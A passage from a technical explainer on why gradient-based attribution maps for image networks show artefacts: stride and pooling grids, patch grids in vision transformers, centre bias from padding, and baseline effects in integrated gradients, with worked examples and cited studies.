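*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values to explain feature importance, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists comparison with SHAP as common practice but warns that checking one explanation method against another can pass on biases they share. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that Shapley values are sensitive to correlations between features, which neighbouring pixels have.

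Most of these objections concern what we can learn about a network's reasoning from a Shapley value. They matter less when Shapley values serve as a common standard for comparing methods, provided that every method is compared under the same definition of absence. It is unclear whether the 2019 study meets this condition. Gradient times input has a built-in baseline of zero, which equals the average colour only if the images were shifted to have a mean of zero, and the study does not give the baseline for DeepSHAP. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a difference in baselines rather than from the method's arithmetic.

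## Why do gradient maps show grids and fine noise?

On ResNet-50, plain gradient maps matched Shapley values about as well as random noise would. They also look noisy, with bright and dark specks alternating from pixel to pixel even on a smooth patch of sky. Some of the specks are random noise, but others form a regular grid that is the same in every image, which is a region bias. The layers that shrink the feature maps cause much of both the noise and the grid.

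### How stride produces a grid

Take a row of pixels and a filter three pixels wide whose weights are all 1. With a stride of two, its outputs are

$$y_1 = x_1+x_2+x_3,\qquad y_2 = x_3+x_4+x_5,\qquad y_3 = x_5+x_6+x_7,$$

and so on. Suppose the network's output is the sum of all the $y$ values. Pixel $x_3$ appears in two windows, so its derivative is 2, while $x_4$ appears in one, so its derivative is 1. Away from the ends of the row, the derivatives run 1, 2, 1, 2. With a stride of one, every interior pixel would appear in three windows and get 3.

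In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, so the pixels in each block of four get counts of 1, 2, 2 and 4. A quarter of the pixels receive 4/9 of the total. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, worked out this overlap for networks that generate images and pointed out that the backward pass of a convolution performs the same operation. The overlap is uneven whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride.

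Stacking several such layers makes the pattern coarser and stronger. With two in a row, the derivatives are 1, 3, 2, 3, repeating every four pixels, and in two dimensions the largest is nine times the smallest. Layers with a stride of one weaken the pattern. For example, adding a layer with a stride of one and three equal weights before the strided layer changes the derivatives from 1, 2, 1, 2 to 5, 4, 5, 4.

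Real filters have unequal weights, which can produce a grid even where the windows do not overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of two, each pixel is multiplied by one weight, so one pixel in each 2 by 2 block has a derivative of −1 and the other three have 1. With a stride of one, each interior pixel would be multiplied by all four weights, and its derivative would be their sum, 2. A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the grid, but Odena and colleagues found that image generators have difficulty cancelling it completely.

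The extreme case is a 1 by 1 filter with a stride of two, which ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain. It uses only one pixel in four, so the other three quarters get no gradient through it. In a ResNet this filter is on the skip connection, and a 3 by 3 filter on the parallel path covers every pixel, so the remaining pixels still get gradient through that path.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) saw a side effect of this in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, when they used gradients to reconstruct images from a ResNet-50's activations. They scored each reconstruction by how closely it reproduced the original image's activations in a second network. With ResNet34 as the second network, the gradient method scored 0.96 and a method using an image generator scored 0.93. With VGG19, which has no strided convolutions, the gradient method scored 0.71 and the generator method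 scored 0.78. This fits the idea that the two ResNets share a grid, so testing on one hides the grid noise produced by the other.

The derivative is correct, and the grid appears because the network depends more on some pixels than on their neighbours. In the all-ones example the output is linear, so with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values of equally bright pixels are in the same proportions as their gradients, 1, 2, 1, 2. A gradient map with this grid is therefore biased compared with an even spread but not compared with Shapley values.

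### Max pooling and average pooling

Max pooling outputs only the largest value in each window. A small change to any other value has no effect, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the largest one. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the values in the window.

Take a 2 by 2 window with the values 10, 8, 8 and 8, and a baseline of zero:

| | Credit to the pixel with 10 | Credit to each pixel with 8 |
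|---|---|---|
| Max pooling, gradient times input | 10 | 0 |
| Max pooling, Shapley value | 4 | 2 |
| Average pooling, either method | 2.5 | 2 |

Under max pooling, any of the four pixels could supply the first 8 units of the output, so the Shapley value splits those equally among them. Only the brightest pixel can supply the last 2, so it gets those as well. The gradient gives all the credit to the brightest pixel, so here, unlike with stride, it differs from the Shapley values. It is also unstable, because a slight change in brightness can make another pixel the brightest and move all the credit to it.

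Whether this produces a grid depends on whether the pooling windows overlap. If they do not, and each position is equally likely to hold the maximum, the specks are noise, not a bias. ResNet's first pooling layer uses 3 by 3 windows with a stride of two, so a pixel lies in one, two or four windows and can hold the maximum in each. If all nine positions in a window hold the maximum equally often, the average derivatives are 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, which again form the stride grid. Odena and colleagues also saw two patterns in gradients: a regular checkerboard and a less organised one that they attributed to max pooling.

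### Measuring the fine detail

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these effects with the Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves from coarse to fine. They averaged the strength of each wave over 1,000 images. On ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet-50, the gradient methods' maps contained more fine detail than those of perturbation methods, with Grad-CAM in between. They report consistent results on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Part of the gap comes from how perturbation methods work. Occlusion, for instance, gives the same score to every pixel under a patch, so its maps cannot contain much fine detail.

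The team then followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50V2. The gradient's share of fine detail jumped at each max pooling layer between the blocks and stayed roughly level within the blocks. An untrained copy behaved in much the same way, so the jumps come from the network's design, not from training. The jumps were smaller when average pooling replaced both the max pooling and the strided convolutions, so this comparison does not separate the effect of max pooling from that of stride.

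VGG16 gives clearer evidence because it shrinks its feature maps only by max pooling. Fine detail in the gradient again increased sharply at each pooling layer, while the convolutions between them smoothed the gradient. With average pooling, the gradient had less fine detail after a pooling layer than after a convolution. Setting the stride of max pooling to one also reduced the fine detail, while raising it from two to four made little difference.

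These spectra record how strong each wave is but not where its peaks fall, so specks that move from image to image count as much as specks that stay put. The spectra therefore do not show how much of the detail is a fixed grid. Separating the grid from the moving specks would require averaging the maps themselves before taking the spectrum.

Fine noise can also arise without downsampling, because differentiation amplifies rapid wiggles. The function $f(t) = t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$ never differs from a straight line by more than 0.01, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000t)$, swings between −9 and 11. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that such wiggles dominate the gradients of ReLU networks and often make their maps grainy. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) also traces part of the problem to the gradient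 operation.

SmoothGrad suppresses these wiggles by averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. It reduces a stride grid much less, because the grid falls on the same pixels in every copy.

### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called FORGrad. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, removes every wave finer than a cutoff, transforms the result back, and computes the attribution map as usual. They chose a cutoff for each combination of network and method by trying many values on 1,280 images, then tested it on 1,280 others.

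They measured success with a faithfulness score, which compares how the network's confidence changes when pixels are added to a blank image, or deleted from the full one, in order of attribution. Each cell of the table gives the score before and after filtering. VarGrad and SquareGrad are variants of SmoothGrad that take the variance and the mean square of the gradients instead of their average.

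| Method | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.34 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
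| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Average gain | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.019 |

The gains from filtering were largest on ResNet50V2 and smallest on the transformer. On ResNet50V2, SmoothGrad improved more than any other method, which fits the idea that SmoothGrad leaves the grid in place for the filter to remove. But filtering made integrated gradients worse on ConvNeXt, even though the search for a cutoff included the option of not filtering. RISE, the best perturbation method, averages random masks weighted by the scores they produce. It still did better than any filtered map on ResNet50V2 (0.41) and ConvNeXt (0.13), but on ResNet50V2 it took about 13 times as long as filtered SmoothGrad.

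Some of the gains depend on how the test fills missing pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of zeros, SmoothGrad's gain on ResNet50V2 fell from 0.14 to 0.03, while the plain gradient's stayed at about 0.1. They also found that smoothness alone does not raise the score, since random smooth blobs scored −0.02 and randomly scattered pixels scored 0.04.

The filter removes much more than a checkerboard. A checkerboard that alternates every pixel is the finest pattern an image can hold, so a very light filter would remove it. But for gradient times input on ResNet50V2, the best cutoff was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering and 0 removes everything. This cutoff leaves only broad patches, so it also removes the coarser grids of later layers, the noise from max pooling and any accurate detail, such as the outline of an ear. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*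 (2025) notes as a further limitation that the cutoff is the same for every image, however much fine detail the image contains.

FORGrad is still used as a comparison method. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applies it to the gradient methods in its experiments and identifies pooling as the likely cause of these methods' poor results on convolutional networks.

### Does the filter remove a distortion or real information?

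A better faithfulness score does not prove that the discarded detail was false. Muzellec and colleagues tested this more directly, using the fact that a gradient predicts the effect of small changes. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the change to pixel $i$ and $g_i$ its derivative, then

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \varepsilon_i g_i.$$

They put filtered gradients into this formula and compared the errors with those of the full gradient. Even heavy filtering increased the error only slightly. Gradients made of zeros, random noise or shuffled values gave larger errors. On ConvNeXt and the transformer, the errors for zeros and shuffled values were about ten times those of the most heavily filtered gradient. They concluded that the fine detail carries no information and can be treated as noise.

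That conclusion depends on which changes they tried, and they do not describe the spatial pattern of $\varepsilon$. Take four pixels with the stride gradient 1, 2, 1, 2. A filter that removes the alternation leaves 1.5 for each. The two gradients then predict the following effects for a small amount $\delta$:

| Change to the four pixels | Full gradient | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten all four by $\delta$ | $6\delta$ | $6\delta$ |
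| Brighten only the second by $\delta$ | $2\delta$ | $1.5\delta$ |
| Brighten and darken in turn by $\delta$ | $-2\delta$ | $0$ |

The full gradient is right in every row because this example is linear. The filtered gradient is right about the patch as a whole but wrong about single pixels. It keeps everything needed to tell whether the classifier relied on a dog's head or its legs, but loses the pixel-level detail needed to find the smallest change that would fool the classifier. Odena and colleagues suggested that uneven gradients might make networks easier to fool in this way, but did not investigate it.

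The detail is more plausibly a distortion when it comes from max pooling. In the window with the values 10, 8, 8 and 8, the gradient is 1, 0, 0 and 0. Smoothing the gradient over the window gives each pixel a quarter, and multiplying by the pixel values gives credits of 2.5, 2, 2 and 2. These are much closer to the Shapley values of 4, 2, 2 and 2 than the unsmoothed credits of 10, 0, 0 and 0. Smoothing can therefore correct the gradient at a pooling layer, although the same filter can hide a real dependence at a strided layer.

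### Removing the grid at its source

Herdt and colleagues' 2024 paper compares three ways to remove the grid at the strided convolutions themselves. The simplest changes only the backward pass. At each strided layer, it makes four copies of the gradient, shifts three of them by one pixel (sideways, down, or both) and averages all four. In a block with 1, 2, 2 and 4, every pixel then gets 2.25. The second runs the layer on four shifted inputs and averages the outputs, which changes the network's predictions.

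The third, the bilinear surrogate, replaces each strided convolution with two convolutions of stride one and a smooth shrinking step between them. The team trained these new layers to reproduce the outputs of the old ones and left the rest of the network unchanged. In all three cases they kept the first strided convolution because they computed their maps in hidden layers, not at the input.

They measured noise by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map. The reductions below are averages over four networks.

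| Method | Bilinear surrogate | Shifted gradients | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 12.6% | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.6% | 12.2% | 15.7% |

Shifting the inputs gave the smoothest maps but reduced ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.3% to 53.3%, while the surrogate kept accuracy at 73.1%. Total variation also counts real edges in the map, so a reduction of about 10% can still mean most of the checkerboard has gone. The visible improvement was in the hidden layers, whereas in the team's ResNet34 examples the DeepLIFT maps at the input looked smooth with or without the changes.

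Their deletion test, in which a lower score is better, supports the view that the grid is partly real. With DeepLIFT on the ImageNet networks, the surrogate's score was 11.8% higher than the original's. Herdt and colleagues suggest that stride makes the original network rely on fewer pixels, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If so, the smoother maps are accurate for the surrogate but miss part of how the original network works.

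### The patch grid in vision transformers

Muzellec and colleagues say FORGrad has a smaller effect on the vision transformer because the transformer has no max pooling or stride. But it does have one strided step, since turning each 16 by 16 patch into a token is the same calculation as a convolution with 16 by 16 filters and a stride of 16.

Let $E_{pk}$ be the weight that connects position $p$ within a patch to the $k$-th number of its token, and let $h_{jk}$ be the output's derivative with respect to that number in patch $j$. The derivative for the pixel is then

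$$g_{jp} = \sum_k E_{pk}\,h_{jk}.$$

The weights $E$ are the same for every patch, so a similar texture can recur every 16 pixels. The values $h$ are shared by all pixels in a patch but can differ between patches, so the map can also change abruptly at patch borders.

Other transformers produce their own grids. In a benchmark of eight networks, Nishankar and colleagues noticed a texture in Swin's gradient maps that lined up with its attention windows, but they did not measure it. They also measured the share of each map that lay inside the object's outline. For the plain gradient, this was 44% on ResNet-50, 30% on a standard vision transformer and 29% on Swin, compared with 18% for an even map. MobileViT, which mixes convolutions with attention, reached 46%, so the drop does not affect every transformer.

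Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, propose a correction for vision transformers that begins by splitting the gradient in two. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a set of weights that itself depends on the input and $B$ is a constant. In an attention layer, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. By the product rule, a small change $\Delta$ to the input changes the output by

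$$L(X)\,\Delta + \bigl(\text{change in } L \text{ caused by } \Delta\bigr)\,X.$$

DAVE keeps the first term, which holds the weights fixed, and drops the second, which describes how the weights would shift, as a source of instability. Dropping the second term understates the importance of a pixel that matters mainly because it directs attention elsewhere. For example, in the product $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ sets the weight and $x_2$ is the value it multiplies, DAVE's first step gives all the credit to $x_2$, while the Shapley value with a baseline of zero splits it equally.

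Dropping the second term does not remove the patch grid, so DAVE also moves the image. It computes the map for 50 copies with random shifts, flips and rotations of up to 20 degrees, undoes each movement on the resulting map and averages the maps. This puts the dog back in its original place each time but leaves the grid in a different place, so the grid averages out. The shifts can reach 22 pixels, a tenth of the image's width and more than a full patch. Added noise smooths the result further, and a final step multiplies it by the pixel values.

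Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on images made by joining four photographs of different categories. They measured the share of positive credit that fell on the photograph of the category being explained. A map that spread credit evenly would score 25%. The four transformers in the table have similar layers but different training. AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP are versions of LRP for transformers.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
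|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

DAVE roughly doubles the score of gradient times input on three of the four networks. Its lead over the best LRP variant ranges from 1.3 to 12 percentage points. On ordinary photographs, where the score is the share of credit inside a box around the object, Chefer-LRP scores higher than DAVE on ViT-B (80.8% against 78.6%), and DAVE leads on the other three networks by at most 2.6 points.

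These scores show that DAVE puts more credit on the right object, but they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from removing the grid. Wróbel and colleagues show the grid fading only in example images. A direct test would be to average the maps over many photographs and then over all 196 patches, leaving a single 16-by-16-pixel map that should be flat if no grid remains.

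## Why do convolutional networks draw attribution to the image centre, even untrained?

The way convolutional networks handle image borders produces high attribution scores in the middle of the image that fade toward the edges. This pattern is much broader than the grid that stride produces, which repeats every few pixels. It can appear even in an untrained network, because a pixel near the border has fewer routes to the output than a pixel in the middle.

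### Counting the paths

A simple example is a network that applies two convolutional layers to a row of pixels. Each layer has a filter three pixels wide, a stride of one and a single zero of padding at each end. All the weights are 1, and the output is the sum of the last layer's values, which equals global average pooling up to a constant factor. A pixel in the middle of the row feeds three units in the first layer, and each of those feeds three in the second, so 9 paths lead from the pixel to the output. The pixel at the end of the row feeds only two units in the first layer. The end unit feeds two units in the second layer and its neighbour feeds three, which makes 5 paths. Because every weight is 1, the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel equals the number of paths from that pixel, so the values in the gradient map are 5, 8, 9, 9 from the end of the row inward.

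In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, as they did for stride, so a central pixel has 81 paths, a pixel halfway along one side has 45 and a corner pixel has 25. *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* points out that the corner pixel would have only one path without padding. Zero padding therefore reduces the centre's advantage but does not remove it. Circular padding, which fills the border with values from the opposite side of the image, gives every pixel 81 paths.

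As with the stride grid, the map is biased compared with an even spread but not compared with Shapley values, because this linear network depends less on its border pixels.

Untrained networks start with random weights, about half of them negative, rather than weights of 1. Each path contributes the product of its weights, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the derivative at every pixel averages zero over many random networks. But if the weights are independent with mean zero, and the network uses zero padding, different paths from the same pixel are uncorrelated, and the typical size of the derivative grows with the square root of the number of paths. The centre's advantage over the corner therefore shrinks from 81 against 25 to 9 against 5.

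The table shows both cases for the two-layer example. Its last two columns give the root mean square of the derivative for random weights with variance 1.

| Padding | Corner, weights of 1 | Centre, weights of 1 | Corner, random weights | Centre, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81 | 1 | 9 |
| Zeros | 25 | 81 | 5 | 9 |
| Circular | 81 | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| Mirror | 81 | 81 | 19 | 9 |

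Mirror padding reflects the image at its border, including the outermost pixels. This gives every pixel the same number of paths to the output, but several of a corner pixel's paths go through the same weights, so their contributions add up instead of partly cancelling. With random weights, the corner therefore has a larger derivative than the centre. The number of paths alone is not enough to predict an untrained network's attribution map.

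These figures are exact only without ReLUs, which switch some paths off. They are also averages over many networks, so a single filter can behave differently. For example, if one linear layer has a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, the derivative of the summed output is zero at every interior pixel, −1 at one end and 1 at the other, so all the attribution goes to the border.

Depth makes the difference larger. A path from a border pixel counts only if it stays inside the image, and it can leave at each extra layer. With ten zero-padded layers and weights of 1, a corner pixel has about 9% as many paths as a pixel far from any border. With random weights, its typical derivative is about 29% as large. Skip connections weaken the effect a little, because they add a path that stays at the same position. In the one-dimensional example, adding one around each layer changes the path counts from 5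 at the border and 9 in the centre to 10 and 16.

The affected band also widens with depth. Each 3 by 3 layer with a stride of one adds one position to its width, and one position in a feature map shrunk eightfold corresponds to eight image pixels. For ResNet-50, *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* calculates a band 180 pixels wide. In a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the bands from opposite sides overlap, so no pixel has the full number of paths and the fade can reach the middle.

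### What untrained networks show

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, a 2026 study of centre bias in untrained networks, provides the main experimental evidence. It changed design components in controlled comparisons and traced the bias to several of them, including zero padding and the growth of receptive fields. The bias persisted with random weights and with random inputs, so learning can't be its only cause and it doesn't depend on a centred object.

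The study found the bias largely absent in vision transformers and in multilayer perceptrons, which have only dense layers. Path counting explains the result for perceptrons. Each pixel connects to every unit of the first layer, so all pixels have the same number of paths to the output and no position is favoured before training.

The study also introduced a corner-shift benchmark, which moves the object, and a Center-Shift Index, which measures how attribution shifts in response. In trained networks, attribution moved partly toward the object's new position, but in networks with random weights the architecture still largely determined where attribution fell. A centre-heavy map from a trained convolutional network can therefore reflect both what the network has learned and the bias of its architecture, and the two are indistinguishable in an ordinary photograph with a centred subject.

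### Why trained and random maps look alike

The study proposes that this bias partly explains why maps from random networks can closely resemble maps from trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues had examined this resemblance in 2018 with their parameter-randomisation test. They took trained networks, including Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, and replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new attribution map with the original.

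Randomising the network's layers substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but guided backpropagation's maps did not change, however much of the network was randomised. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the pixel ranking kept the signs of the scores. The maps stayed similar when pixels were ranked by absolute value, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. When the signs were kept, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

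To explain the visible outlines, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Let $w_{kl}$ be the filter's weights, with $k$ and $l$ each running from −1 to 1, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. For a pixel away from the border, the derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,\,l} w_{kl}\;a_{i+k,\,j+l}.$$

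In a uniform patch of sky, all nine ReLUs around a pixel are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same derivative. Where the sky meets a roof, only some of the ReLUs are active, so the derivative changes. The map can therefore trace the roofline even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for deeper networks.

At a zero-padded corner, only four of the nine terms exist, whatever the image shows. This is the simplest case of the path-count effect. An untrained network's map can therefore contain outlines from the photograph as well as a fade toward the border caused by the network's architecture. Replacing the photograph with random inputs removes the outlines, so the fade can be seen on its own.

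The plain gradient passed the randomisation test but could still have centre bias, because the test compares individual pixels, while centre bias is a gradual change in their average magnitude across the image. Suppose two maps are made by multiplying the same centre-heavy pattern, whose standard deviation is 30% of its mean, by separate normally distributed noise. The correlation between their absolute values is only about 0.13. The maps would look unrelated pixel by pixel, but averaging the absolute values of each kind of map over many images would show the same bright centre.

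### The reply about signs and black pixels

The measured similarity can also be too high. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to a workshop paper by some of the people behind the randomisation test. That paper had reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the maps of trained and randomised networks. Sundararajan and Taly examined integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black.

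They blamed two choices in the analysis. The first was taking absolute values, which treats a pixel that counts for the digit "8" the same as one that counts against it. The correlation dropped to zero when the signs were kept. The second was including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives a black pixel zero attribution, so these pixels tie at zero in both maps, whatever the networks have learned. Even two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places.

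When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised. It did not fall further because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which is the same for both networks. They confirmed this by multiplying pairs of unrelated random maps by the same digit, which gave an average correlation of 0.42.

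The reply weakens the claim that integrated gradients does not depend on the network's weights. As Sundararajan and Taly say, it is not a general defence of the method, and it covers only one method on one dataset. The later and fuller paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs. Both sides agree that the signs change, and they differ mainly over how important the unsigned maps are. Those maps matter in practice because many heatmaps show only the size of each score.

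The unsigned map is the right one for examining centre bias, because the path count affects the size of a random network's derivatives but not their sign. Averaging signed maps over many random networks would therefore cancel the pattern. The maps from two random convolutional networks share the same fade toward the border, much as both maps in the MNIST experiment share the brightness of the digit.

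*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that other ways of studying networks also produce plausible explanations of random networks. These include probing, which trains a simple classifier on a network's internal values, and even causal analyses. The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

### Blind spots from padding

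Padding also changes a trained network's behaviour, sometimes enough to cause mistakes. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the scene had shifted only slightly. When they gave the detector a completely black image, the first layer's feature maps were constant. In the second layer, the outermost values differed from the rest because the filters there overlapped the zeros of the padding. This border of differing values widened with each layer, and by the eighth it had started to spread inward as lines.

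One of the resulting bands, near the top of the image, raised the detector's score for "background" and lowered its score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light in the band scored 7%, far below the threshold for detection. Moving the scene up or down made the light detectable. Mirror padding also allowed the detector to find lights in the former blind spot.

An attribution map that assigned little importance to the missed light would be correct, because the light hardly affected the output. Changing the padding helped, but replacing the attribution method would not have.

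Zero padding often affects opposite edges of the image differently. A row of 224 values with a zero added at each end has 226 positions. If a window three positions wide moves two positions at a time, it starts at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and its last stop covers positions 223 to 225. It therefore includes the zero on the left but never reaches the one on the right. In ResNet and MobileNet, this happens at all five layers that halve the feature maps, so their padding is effectively only at the top and left.

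A 225 by 225 pixel image avoids the problem because the last window ends exactly on the right-hand zero padding each time the network halves the resolution. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five networks at this size, adding one row and one column of constant values so that the images contained no new information. The filters became much more symmetric, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, including a rise from 75.65% to 76.01% for ResNet-50.

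The asymmetry also shifts where attribution peaks. ResNet-50 has the same asymmetry with a 256 by 256 pixel image, and its path count peaks above and to the left of the centre. A test that compares a central square with the four borders combined would miss this shift. VGG shrinks its feature maps with unpadded 2 by 2 pooling, so it treats opposite sides alike at the standard 224 pixels.

### Filters that detect the border

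Some filters learn to detect padding. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched three trained networks for these filters by comparing each filter's outputs along the border with its outputs elsewhere. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Ordinary edge detectors also respond to padding, because a row of zeros beside a bright image looks like an edge. To exclude edge detectors, they counted a filter only if its border outputs also differed from its most extreme interior outputs, with a threshold of 0.5 for both comparisons.

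Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found 81 filters that respond to zero padding at the image border in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or about 2% of the filters they examined. Lowering the detection threshold to 0.4 raised ResNet-50's total to 193. About three quarters of the filters detected only one side of the image. In the examples they plotted, the response to the border disappeared when they replaced the zeros with reflected image content. One filter responded a full row away from the padding, where it could not overlap any zeros, so it must have received the information from an earlier layer.

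These filters can offset the effect of border pixels having fewer paths to the output. A trained network may use some of those paths heavily, so its maps need not fade toward the border as an untrained network's do. The padding itself never appears in an attribution map, because the map scores only the image's pixels. Methods that subtract the output for a baseline image also remove any effect the padding has equally on both images.

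### What centred photographs add

A network that can detect the border can learn where objects usually are. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) demonstrated this with networks that predict where a driver looks. It trained networks with the same number of parameters but different receptive fields to reproduce a target area. Networks with wider receptive fields came closer to the target, because more of their units could get position information from the zeros at the border. Randomly cropping the training images prevented every network from learning the target's position, because the padding was added after the crop and so its position relative to the target changed each time.

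Those maps showed the networks' predictions, not attribution. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* connects the location of training objects with attribution more directly. It used U-nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel. One group trained on objects in the central 30% of the image, and another on objects outside the central 70%. Only the first group's gradient maps changed greatly when the objects moved to the edge. Both groups were U-nets, so the difference must come from the training data.

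This result also means that the design cannot fully explain the maps after training. If zero padding alone determined them, both groups would have reacted to the edge in the same way. Training on photographs of centred objects does little to strengthen a network's responses near the border, so it probably preserves a centre bias that objects spread more evenly across the image would reduce.

### Position in vision transformers

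A standard vision transformer has no zero padding, and attention alone does not encode a patch's position. The network gets this information from positional encodings. In the simplest version, it adds a learned vector to each patch token. These vectors are random before training, so they favour no particular part of the image. This fits the 2026 study, which found almost no centre bias in untrained transformers.

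Training can change this bias towards the centre. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to decide from a patch's token whether the patch belonged to an object or to the background. It found a substantial spatial bias across 25 transformers, which it attributes to photographs tending to have their subject near the centre. Probes on pretrained networks did far better than a guess based on position alone, and much better than probes on random features. The paper concludes that a transformer has to learn to separate objects from background and does not get this ability from its design. The probes also learned from natural photographs, so part of the spatial bias may come from them and not from the transformers.

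Newer transformers often use rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens instead of giving each position its own vector. Their attribution maps can still have position bias. ModernBERT uses rotary encodings, and its plain gradient maps were still far from even in Kamp and colleagues' experiment on strings of periods and commas. Some image transformers also bring back the convolutional mechanism. PVT-v2, for example, has no separate positional encodings and gets position information from zero-padded convolutions, so the finding for standard vision transformers may not apply to it.

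## Why do pixels close to the baseline colour get little credit?

As in the handwritten digits example, integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, so a black object can be missing from its own heatmap.

Integrated gradients uses a baseline to deal with outputs that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input. Their method instead averages the gradient along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

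$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and $x - x'$ is 2, so the credit is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the credits of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ for any baseline. This property is called completeness.

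The bias comes from the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, its credit is zero, however steep the gradient. If the two values are close, the pixel needs a very large gradient to get any noticeable credit.

### One dark pixel, two answers

For example, the model $f(x) = 1 - x$ takes a single pixel as input, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its output rises as the pixel gets darker, and its gradient is −1 everywhere. For a nearly black pixel with $x = 0.05$, the output is 0.95. The pixel's credit is $(0.05 - 0)\times(-1) = -0.05$ with a black baseline and $(0.05 - 1)\times(-1) = +0.95$ with a white one.

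Both results satisfy completeness, because the output is 1 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one. The first explains why the output is slightly lower than for pure black, and the second explains why it is much higher than for white. The second result is therefore the one needed to tell whether the pixel's darkness raised the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, which would rule out black here. With more pixels, that check is not enough. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$ responds to a bright pixel beside a dark one. At the input $(1, 0)$ its output is 1, and both an all-black and an all-white baseline pass the check:

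| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Credit to the bright pixel | Credit to the dark pixel |
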